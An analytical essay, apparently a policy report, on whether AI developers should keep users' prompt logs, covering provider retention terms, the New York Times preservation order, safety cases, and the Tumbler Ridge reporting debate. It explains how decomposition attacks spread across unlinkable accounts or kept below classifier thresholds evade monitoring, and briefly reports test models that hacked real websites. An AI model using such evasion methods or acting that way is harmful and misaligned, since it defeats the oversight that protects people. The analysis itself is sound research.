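| OpenAI API, ZDR | 23 November 2026 | None, apart from the exceptions above | OpenAI, for the exceptions | Images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI API, Private Retention | 23 November 2026 | Content in encrypted logs | OpenAI | Same images, or where the law requires it |
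| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | 23 November 2026 | Flagged content | OpenAI | Yes |
| Fable, directly from Anthropic or through Claude Platform on AWS | 9 November 2026 | All, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | Flagged content, by Anthropic |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock at launch | 9 June 2026 | All, for 30 days | Anthropic, under AWS's terms | By Anthropic |
| Fable on Bedrock now | November 2026 | All, for up to 30 days | AWS | Flagged content, by AWS |
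| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | November 2026 | Flagged content, for up to 30 days | AWS | Automated analysis |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | November 2026 | None | None | None |
| Fable on Google Cloud | Autumn 2026 | All, for 30 days | Google Cloud | Not specified |
| Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Autumn 2026 | All, for 30 days | Not specified | Not specified |

Anthropic says it keeps prompts and answers for "at least 30 days", and AWS says "up to 30 days". Both probably mean about a month in practice, but the wording matters to an investigator, who can rely only on a minimum, and to a customer worried about privacy, who cares more about the maximum.

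### The New York Times preservation order

A company can keep these deletion promises only when the law allows it to delete. A copyright case tested OpenAI's promise in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and its case was later combined with those of other news organisations and authors in the federal court in Manhattan. The news organisations claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyright, so they wanted records of what ChatGPT had told people.

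In May 2025 a New York federal court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. If a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation that June, it would disappear from her screen, but OpenAI would keep a copy in a separate store. OpenAI also had to keep API logs that it would normally have erased after 30 days.

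According to OpenAI's answers to customers' questions, published by the software developer Simon Willison, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers using ZDR. OpenAI was not storing content from those API customers, so it had none to preserve.

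OpenAI's general duty to preserve data ended as of 26 September 2025. On 9 October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the parties' agreement to end it (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI could then resume deleting new data on its usual schedule, but it had to keep most of what it had already set aside. The agreement let it stop preserving data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

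The remaining stored data dates from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It begins a month before the order, presumably because OpenAI had not yet erased conversations that people had deleted in the preceding weeks. If the Frankfurt bank had been using OpenAI's API on default terms that summer, OpenAI would have kept its logs well past the usual 30 days, until the agreement released European data from the order. OpenAI would have kept an American company's logs even longer. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* shows that the litigation was still producing filings in October 2026.

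An order to preserve records doesn't require a company to give them to the other side, so the handover took a separate order. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The sample came from consumer accounts and ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it predated the preservation order and contained conversations OpenAI would have had without that order.

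OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied the news organisations' work, and said the organisations had conceded this. If that is right, fewer than 2,000 conversations were relevant. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) also cited Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the failure of anonymisation. The concern is reasonable, because a person who tells a chatbot her job, town and illness may be recognisable without her name. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

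Judge Wang rejected that proposal. She reasoned that conversations that reproduced no news articles could still matter because OpenAI was defending its use of the articles as fair use under US copyright law. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported.

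Two months later Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predated a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles, so they were more likely to contain the copying the plaintiffs were looking for.

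## The argument that developers must be able to inspect stored logs

A court can't make a company hand over logs it hasn't kept, so a provider that deleted every prompt immediately would avoid most such disputes. Anthropic nevertheless decided in 2026 to keep more logs. In its August risk report, which assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the company predicted that customers would dislike 30-day retention and that it might lose business over the policy. It called the policy "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

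The full argument has five premises:

1. The model could help someone do serious harm.
2. Real-time checks miss some of the requests that would lead to it.
3. Some attacks show only across many requests or accounts.
4. Finding those attacks requires stored content, meaning the prompts and answers themselves.
5. The developer has to do the finding.

The conclusion holds only if all five premises are true. The evidence is fairly good for the first premises and gets weaker further down the list. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some attacks are visible only across many requests, but disagree about whether the developer has to see the text.

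### How a safety case depends on monitoring

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and applies it to AI. The simplest safety case for a model is that it isn't capable enough to do the harm in question. Developers can support that argument with tests before release, without monitoring users. Once a model is capable enough to do the harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, and those safeguards have to keep working after release against people trying to get round them.

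Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote such a case for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the developer's AI assistant does not raise the expected amount of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. The case focuses on novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays a red team, a group hired to beat the safeguards, to extract answers to a list of harmful requests, and records how long each member takes. A quantitative model then estimates how much harm novices would still do if misuse took them that much longer.

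This case relies on logs for account bans. Classifiers check every request and answer, block the harmful ones and log each incident. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the incidents are bad enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their score instead of banning them, because people who keep losing their accounts have little time left to look for weaknesses. A separate team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

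Suppose, using invented numbers, that a red-teamer needs 30 hours to get the answers and would have had four accounts banned along the way, and that replacing each one takes ten hours. The developer counts 70 hours in total. If it stored no flags, it couldn't recognise a repeat offender, so it would have no grounds for the bans and could count only 30 hours. More novices would then find the attempt worthwhile, and the estimated risk might cross the threshold.

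The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also updates its models every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, including those its output classifier identifies. Somebody has to save the text of those jailbreaks, but it is only a small part of the traffic. The listed safeguards need stored flags and some flagged text, but none of them needs a month of everybody's ordinary conversations.

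Anthropic's reports changed on this point within six months. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company relied on real-time classifiers, payments of up to $45,000 to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on nearly any forbidden question in an area), and searches of the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked keys. It had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found such monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". By August, it called 30-day retention essential.

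This is partly a reversal, but Anthropic was writing about different dangers. The February passage concerns jailbreaks that would help someone build a weapon. The August case for retention is based largely on cyberattacks, and in the meantime Anthropic had released models that were much better at hacking. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic also described attackers who used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, several of whom it had caught only by looking across many requests.

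Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known weapons. Anthropic expects the argument to need restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways of quickly detecting violations and acting on them. As written, the policy means a developer with good enough restrictions could make this argument without any means of detecting violations.

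Monitoring also supports the separate argument that Anthropic's models are not themselves doing something dangerous inside the company. These records come from Anthropic's own staff and agents, so customers' privacy isn't at stake, but the same practical problem comes up. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long blog review of the August document, describes automated monitors that scan samples of this traffic. A filter then removes false alarms, and people read about 50 of the remaining records a week. The filter cut false alarms roughly 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. So a monitor can correctly flag a log that no person reads.

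How hard someone has tried to fool a monitor also matters to a safety case. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most of the remaining internal use of its frontier agents.

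### Serious harm and imperfect checks

The evidence that models can help people do serious harm is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. In one trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic says it is hard to infer from such results what a real attacker could do over several months.

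Hacking with AI already has actual victims. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. The group used older models, not Fable or Mythos, which may mean that the newer models' safeguards work, or that the attackers were content with what they had. This makes the retention policy slightly odd, because it restricts ZDR for models with no reported hacking cases but lets customers with ZDR keep using the older models that do have them. The policy makes more sense as a precaution about what the newer models could do than as a response to past attacks.

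More testing before release can't show a developer everything a model will be able to do afterwards. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that outsiders can make a released model more capable by giving it tools, more computing power or restricted data. One of their examples is Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Google built Big Sleep itself, but other groups have built similar systems on models they didn't make. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore recommend monitoring after release. Their argument gives developers a reason to learn how people use a model, but it doesn't establish that anyone must keep those people's prompts.

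Real-time checks don't catch everything. Outside testers have found ways past Anthropic's classifiers, and in February the company admitted that fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped. But it knew of no highly effective jailbreak that had been publicly available in the previous six months or more. It had earlier predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the checks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work in varied real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

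Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers that block biological content, because biologists can't work with a model that refuses to discuss pathogens. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Someone who stole a key from such a customer would also bypass the classifiers, and Anthropic lists ongoing monitoring of these customers' usage among its defences. So even the report that gave offline monitoring a low priority relied on monitoring for accounts where the classifiers wouldn't stop an attacker.

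There is also a technical reason to check conversations twice. A real-time classifier has to be fast and use little compute because a user is waiting for an answer, while a classifier that runs afterwards can take longer and be more accurate. But this alone would justify keeping logs only briefly. If the slower check finished within an hour, the provider could delete every conversation it cleared at that point.

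### Attacks spread over many requests

The case for keeping text longer depends on attacks whose parts look harmless. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a forbidden task into questions that a model will answer, then combines the answers. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A penetration tester might ask either question in routine work. Together the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, although a penetration tester might also ask both.

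The experiments in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) support this. In them, the attacker could use weaker models for part of the work, and the defender could track questions across separate conversations. Decomposition attacks beat the best single-conversation jailbreaks. A monitor that looked for clusters of harmful questions across conversations reduced misuse, but the attacks still often got past it.

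For biological weapons, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. This gives a monitor many chances to notice, but if someone spread 60 questions evenly over six months, a 30-day log would never contain more than about ten of them. Anthropic also concedes that a person might get a detailed plan in one session and never return, in which case there would be no other sessions to connect it to.

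An example with invented numbers shows what a provider gains by looking across requests. Suppose a real-time check flags 3% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an honest user's, each flag is independent of the others, and each person sends 200 requests. On average, the attacker gets six flags and the honest user gets 0.2.

If the provider acts on a single flag, the attacker escapes only when all 200 requests pass, which has a probability of 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. But an honest user's chance of being flagged at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the provider waits for three flags, it misses about 6% of attackers but almost never accuses an honest user.

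| Rule | Attackers caught | Honest users accused |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one flag | 99.8% | 18% |
| Act on three flags | 94% | 0.1% |

Remembering earlier flags turns a check that would be intolerable on its own into a fairly good one, but only if the attacker stays in one account. If he spreads the 200 requests over 20 accounts that the provider can't link, each account sends ten requests and has about a 0.3% chance of reaching three flags. The provider then has about a 5% chance of catching even one of the accounts.

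If the provider could tell that the 20 accounts belonged together, it could add up their flags and get back to 94%. Payment details or internet addresses might reveal the link, but they can also link unrelated people. Twenty honest colleagues who share an office internet address would send 4,000 requests between them, and their combined flags would have about a 76% chance of reaching three.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) generalises this result. In its model, the defender can use every statistical clue about which accounts belong together but never learns for certain. If the defender may block only a small, fixed share of honest requests, an attacker who can keep retrying will almost surely succeed eventually, even against the best possible policy. The defender does better if honest requests come from recognisable groups and the attacker's come from new ones.

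A patient attacker with many accounts can therefore defeat this kind of monitoring. Monitoring across requests works best against an attacker with only one account, and a thief with a stolen company key is often in that position. He can't easily create more keys belonging to the bank in Frankfurt, so all the flags he triggers are recorded against the same account.

The example makes the provider's task look easier than it is in two other ways. Real flags are not independent. A toxicologist asks about poisons all day, so if one of her questions triggers the check, others probably will too, and she could reach three flags in one morning. An attacker can also learn what triggers the check. If he cuts his flag rate from 3% to 0.5%, the three-flag rule catches him only about 8% of the time.

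Attackers are also rare, so most accusations would be wrong. With a million honest users and 100 attackers, the three-flag rule would pick out about 1,100 honest users and 94 attackers, which makes only about one accusation in thirteen right. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and granted 1,700 of them, about 3%, but real errors are hard to count because some people it banned wrongly presumably never appealed.

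### Cases that Anthropic found

Published cases tend to give much more detail about the attack than about which records led the developer to the attacker. Anthropic reports that the Russian group had built automated workflows that rewrote its malicious software whenever a security product detected it, and that its human operators mostly stepped in to adjust the workflows. Anthropic could hardly have learned this from request times and token counts, so investigators must have seen prompts, answers or files that the agent handled. But Anthropic doesn't say what first drew attention to the group. A flag might have been enough to start the investigation, and investigators might have needed the text only to understand what the group was doing.

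Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole an AI key and used it for about three weeks, a case in which how long logs were kept could have mattered. With a 30-day log, an investigator who found the theft on the last day could go back to the first request and work out which other organisations to warn. A seven-day log would no longer include the first two weeks. However, if anyone was monitoring the traffic, it still took them three weeks to stop the thief.

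Other attacks in the same group of cases ended much sooner. One intruder went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Daily offline monitoring would have missed the first attack entirely and might have caught the second halfway through. When attacks are this fast, logs are mostly useful for protecting later targets.

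The most direct evidence for looking across requests comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which relays Anthropic's statement that it caught several of the compromised accounts only that way. This is plausible, but it is the company's own description, and "looking across requests" could mean reading a month of text or noticing that a key was suddenly ten times busier.

Logs can also help a developer assess misuse that someone else discovered. When an outside tip exposed the contractors who were using a stolen key in April, Anthropic reviewed the logs to judge whether they had done anything dangerous, as thezvi notes. Without the logs, Anthropic would have had to guess at the consequences.

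All these cases come from traffic that Anthropic could examine in some form, so they can't show how much misuse occurs where it keeps no data. If there is a lot, the published cases understate the need for logs. If there is very little, ZDR customers may be bearing the burden of a problem that mostly occurs elsewhere.

### Flags or full text

Every calculation in the invented example uses only the number of flags on each account, so a provider that discarded every prompt and kept only the flags could ban exactly the same people. Detecting an attack that shows only across requests therefore doesn't necessarily require stored content. A provider can keep the result of each analysis after discarding the data, and counting needs only those results. Anthropic is too quick to argue that it isn't sufficient to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data at once.

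Counting flags doesn't work when misuse raises none, as when an attacker has learned to stay below the classifier's threshold. In Houze's example, either conversation alone might not trigger a check, so the provider would have to compare what the person asked in each. Anthropic makes the same point about state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which it says become visible only when classifiers can examine many requests together.

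Stored content also lets a provider investigate questions it hadn't thought of when the exchanges took place. Anthropic had to do this in 2026, when it discovered that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap had lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the recording of flags, so Anthropic had no flags to count, but it still had the transcripts.

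Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

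Without the transcripts, Anthropic could only have said that it didn't know. This is probably the best public example of why stored text matters, although no ZDR customer was involved. It is weaker support for the 30-day rule, because logs deleted after 30 days would have covered only about one of the eleven months, and Anthropic would still have had to guess about the other ten.

The amount a provider needs to store thus depends on the job:

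| What the provider keeps | What it can do later |
|---|---|
| Flags and account numbers | Count flags and ban repeat offenders |
| Flags and the text that triggered them | Check whether a flag was right, and repair the weakness behind a jailbreak |
| All prompts and answers for 30 days | Look for patterns that no check flagged, and run a new detector over the past month |

Keeping only flagged text would already help the 1,100 honest users in the example considerably, since a reviewer could see that the toxicologist was writing a hospital protocol. Keeping the rest is worthwhile only if the provider expects its first check to miss important attacks and expects to find them by searching the stored text later. Both are reasonable expectations for a new and unusually capable model. Knowing how often such searches succeed would settle the matter, but Anthropic's "several" is about the closest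 public evidence. Keeping more text also increases what could leak or what a court could demand.

### Who has to do the looking

The developer has some advantages in inspecting logs. It knows its model's weaknesses, including jailbreaks that it has not yet fixed or made public. It also sees many customers at once, so it could recognise a campaign where each customer sees only one strange episode.

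The customer, like the bank in the Frankfurt theft, knows best what it has authorised. But nobody can rely on a customer to report itself, and a dishonest employee might be in charge of the logs. Somebody outside the customer's organisation therefore has to be able to detect some kinds of misuse.

That outsider does not have to be the developer. Anthropic considers it essential to retain traffic from certain models, yet it lets AWS hold and review those models' traffic on Bedrock. Unless it regards Bedrock as a dangerous exception, it must think a competent host can review the logs adequately. The drawback of relying on hosts is that an attacker who divides his work between Amazon's and Google's clouds leaves part of the record with each company, and neither can compare the two parts.

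The developer can also do some of its own checking without customers' logs. Anthropic regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to its models on AWS, Google Cloud and its own service to verify that the classifiers block the same content on all three. A test like this could reveal that a host had accidentally switched off a safeguard, but not what a particular attacker is doing.

OpenAI disputes that a developer's staff need to see the text. The company announced in August 2026, the week after Anthropic's risk report appeared, that it was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. According to Axios, software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while the prompts and answers stay on the customer's own systems or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. If this works well, only the developer's software would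 need to inspect stored logs, which many customers would find much easier to accept. Without the text, however, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether the software was right, so somebody, perhaps the customer, would still have to read the conversation.

A developer with access to logs may also fail to check them. Anthropic argued in August that its automated monitoring would probably reveal seriously misbehaving models. In reply, thezvi questioned whether the company would notice, saying it had missed unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of its own tests, including three in which models hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

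When only the developer can read the logs, outsiders also have to accept its account of what they contain. After those incidents, Anthropic assured Congress that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the same behaviour. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar called this an assertion that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs".

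## The argument against keeping logs

Casar's office wanted logs of Anthropic's own tests, but most inference logs contain other people's words, and many of those people would prefer that nobody kept them. Their argument is roughly that people put private thoughts, clients' secrets and source code into prompts, and once a company stores the prompts, a thief can steal them, a court can demand them, and the company can find new uses for them or change its rules about who may see them. They say that almost everyone whose text the company stores has done nothing wrong, and that it could stop the few who have by less intrusive means.

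People argue against keeping logs for different reasons. Civil-liberties groups object to companies monitoring what people write. Banks routinely monitor their own staff and mostly object to someone else holding the record.

### What prompts give away

Prompts contain secrets, and they contain more now that people use agents. Willing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that an agent able to navigate systems and write code can reach far more company information than a model that reads one customer-service transcript. A log of the Frankfurt bank's coding agent could contain a database password or a depositor's name that the programmer never typed.

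Some professions also have rules about who may read certain information. Customers told Anthropic that only their own people can review flagged prompts, because they handle privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and other restricted information. If a defence lawyer asks a model to find holes in her client's alibi, an outside reviewer who reads the prompt learns something the lawyer has a duty to keep secret.

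Individuals have no compliance department, but they may have more to lose than companies do. Someone who wants to hurt himself might tell a chatbot because the conversation feels private, and he might stop confiding in it if he learned that a stranger could read what he wrote. Nobody seems to have studied how many people would stop.

The same banks and law firms already keep email and contracts on other companies' servers, so sensitivity alone can't justify objecting to AI logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains why AI might be different. Customers expect a big cloud company to leave their data alone unless a warrant or some other predictable legal process requires it to look. An AI developer may look when it decides that a prompt is unsafe, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its specific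 criteria. This difference has narrowed, since AWS staff may now read flagged Fable prompts too. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

### What can happen to a stored copy

The same article warns hospitals and banks that a promise not to train on their data is different from a promise not to keep it. If a company keeps the data, it can honor its promise only as long as it behaves well and the courts let it. Thieves can't steal and courcan't demand data the company doesn't have, which is why the New York Times preservation order didn't affect OpenAI's zero-retention API customers.

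Signal, an encrypted messaging app, follows this reasoning about as far as possible by not collecting its users' data or tracking whom they talk to. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, acknowledges the drawback, which is that there is almost certainly illegal activity on the app that nobody at Signal knows about.

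Anthropic addresses this risk by limiting how long it keeps logs, so a thief who broke in would find a month of Fable prompts rather than several years' worth. But, as Babu reported for Reuters in June 2026, Anthropic can keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a violation of the usage policy. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic could keep a toxicologist's questions about poison long after deleting her other prompts.

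There is less evidence for new uses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and concludes that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent. But the order sets up a voluntary scheme for sharing models, not customers' prompts, and Forrester gives no example of the government receiving prompts.

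Changes to access rules are much easier to document. Anthropic's June rule overrode zero-retention agreements the company had already signed. The rule didn't expose anything customers had sent earlier, and customers could refuse it by staying with older models. But Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model (Anthropic's name for the group that includes Fable 5) overnight, so a company that had turned Fable down might still have its data pass through it.

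Customers also had a recent reason to doubt Anthropic's discretion. According to The Decoder, the company had planned to secretly make Fable 5 perform worse for users who were trying to train competing models. It dropped the plan after protests and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Customers who read about this hidden policy may not want to rely on a company's unpublished rules for reading prompts, even though the policy had nothing to do with logs.

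Anthropic records every time an employee opens retained data. This restrains a curious employee more than it restrains the company, which writes the policy and can change it, as it did in customers' favour in September.

### Storing everyone's text to find a few attackers

According to Forrester, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had tuned them to err on the side of caution, so some of those sessions are harmless too. The 30-day rule nevertheless requires keeping the logs of every session. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they search her papers, but a provider that stores everything collects the records before it looks for a reason.

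Anthropic has a good reply when the customer is a business. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank has done nothing wrong, and the traffic on its account is the evidence that could reveal the theft. The reply is less persuasive for a person whose account holds only her own conversations.

She also has less choice. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to Free, Plus, Go or Pro users of ChatGPT. The businesses that objected to retention in 2026 could renegotiate their contracts or switch providers. Consumers, whose prompts may be the most intimate, gained nothing from the dispute.

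### Customers' reactions to the June rule

Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms, Babu wrote on 10 June, citing The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that one concern was that a rival might gain access to flagged material during an investigation. Microsoft nevertheless offered Fable 5 to its customers as an optional preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It warns administrators that when a model requires retention, the provider controls the stored data, which may leave the customer's region.

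The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its tests work only if the model has never seen the questions, so *ARC Prize Verified* requires a zero-retention agreement with every provider. Even then, the foundation calls the questions "semi-private", because it has to send them to other companies' servers and expects some to leak over time. Anthropic had promised not to train on retained data, but that wasn't enough for the foundation, presumably because one leaked copy could spoil a set of questions that takes about a year to replace.

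Other testers, namely Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the team behind a test called Agents' Last Exam, accepted the rule and published results, although some evaluators held back their proprietary prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic considered Fable 5 dangerous enough to need extra monitoring, but the monitoring rule deprived the public of one of the independent measurements of what the model could do. ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* does list scores for a later version, Fable 5.2, dated 9 November, by which time Anthropic was granting eligible customers an exemption.

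How many ordinary businesses stayed away is less clear. DeepLearning.AI wrote in its comparison that "many" did, but gave no figure. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the US export directive took it off the market until July, so low use in June is weak evidence that log retention put customers off. When the model came back, JetStream Security (2026), a vendor that stands to gain from such worries, repeated its warning to customers in medicine, finance and law.

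Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had "found it difficult" to use models with retention. It consulted more than 100 of them, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The testimonials it then published are marketing, but they indicate what banks dislike. Wells Fargo's security chief, whom Help Net Security names as Munish Kumar Sharma, praised a design in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". He did not object to logs being kept or to Anthropic's software searching them. The ARC Prize Foundation had a stronger objection, because a copy of its questions is a risk wherever it is stored.

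### The Tumbler Ridge account

The hardest case for both sides involves a consumer account that OpenAI did inspect. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at a local secondary school, and shot herself, according to DW.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned her but did not tell the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning". SOFX reports that OpenAI's leadership overruled staff warnings about her, but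 O'Leary does not mention any disagreement in the letter.

OpenAI also said it keeps its threshold high because having police turn up at an account holder's door can be distressing, according to SeekYourSounds. The outlet reports that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged beforehand, and that the province says the company didn't mention the account. OpenAI says it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative.

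After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed that account.

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria for going to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Work on the criteria began "several months" before the letter, so they may already have been looser before the attack. She doesn't mention in the letter whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had banned under the old criteria. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and British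 Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", as The Next Web (2026) reported.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is now among those demanding a user's chats. In February, the commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for its applications' "specific interactions" with the attacker. OpenAI didn't comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Families of victims have also sued, and by July the province was planning legal action (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

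The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists a duty for chatbot services to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations". The companies would also have to disclose any criteria they have for passing chats to the RCMP when somebody might kill or seriously injure another person, though they would not have to adopt such criteria. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will take this clause as encouragement to report anyway, and that police will receive private conversations for which they would otherwise need a judge's approval. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the minister responsible had just cited Tumbler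 Ridge in its defence.

People who want more reporting cite the Tumbler Ridge case because somebody at OpenAI had read the record and responded only with a ban. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes a legal duty to report serious threats after experts have screened the content. It concedes that the duty might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm wasn't necessarily clear.

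Opponents of routine surveillance start from the same facts. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a low threshold for reporting users to police would expose harmless people to investigation, and that the same standard would presumably spread to email, text messages and documents stored online. He would require companies to publish their referral criteria and the number of referrals they make each year. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy calls reporting a last resort that does nothing until harm is close, and would rather require companies to design safer systems. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary civil-liberties group, warns that the proposals could bring Canadians' private AI conversations "under state surveillance and control" (JCCF, 2026).

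The rarer attackers are, the more reports a lower threshold would produce about people who would never attack anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that two of the owners will go on to attack someone. If the company reported all 10,000, 9,998 of the reports would be about people who would not. Many Canadians might still accept that to prevent another Tumbler Ridge, particularly if a trained person made a phone call first, but they might feel differently if armed officers arrived at a teenager's house because of a horror story he was writing.

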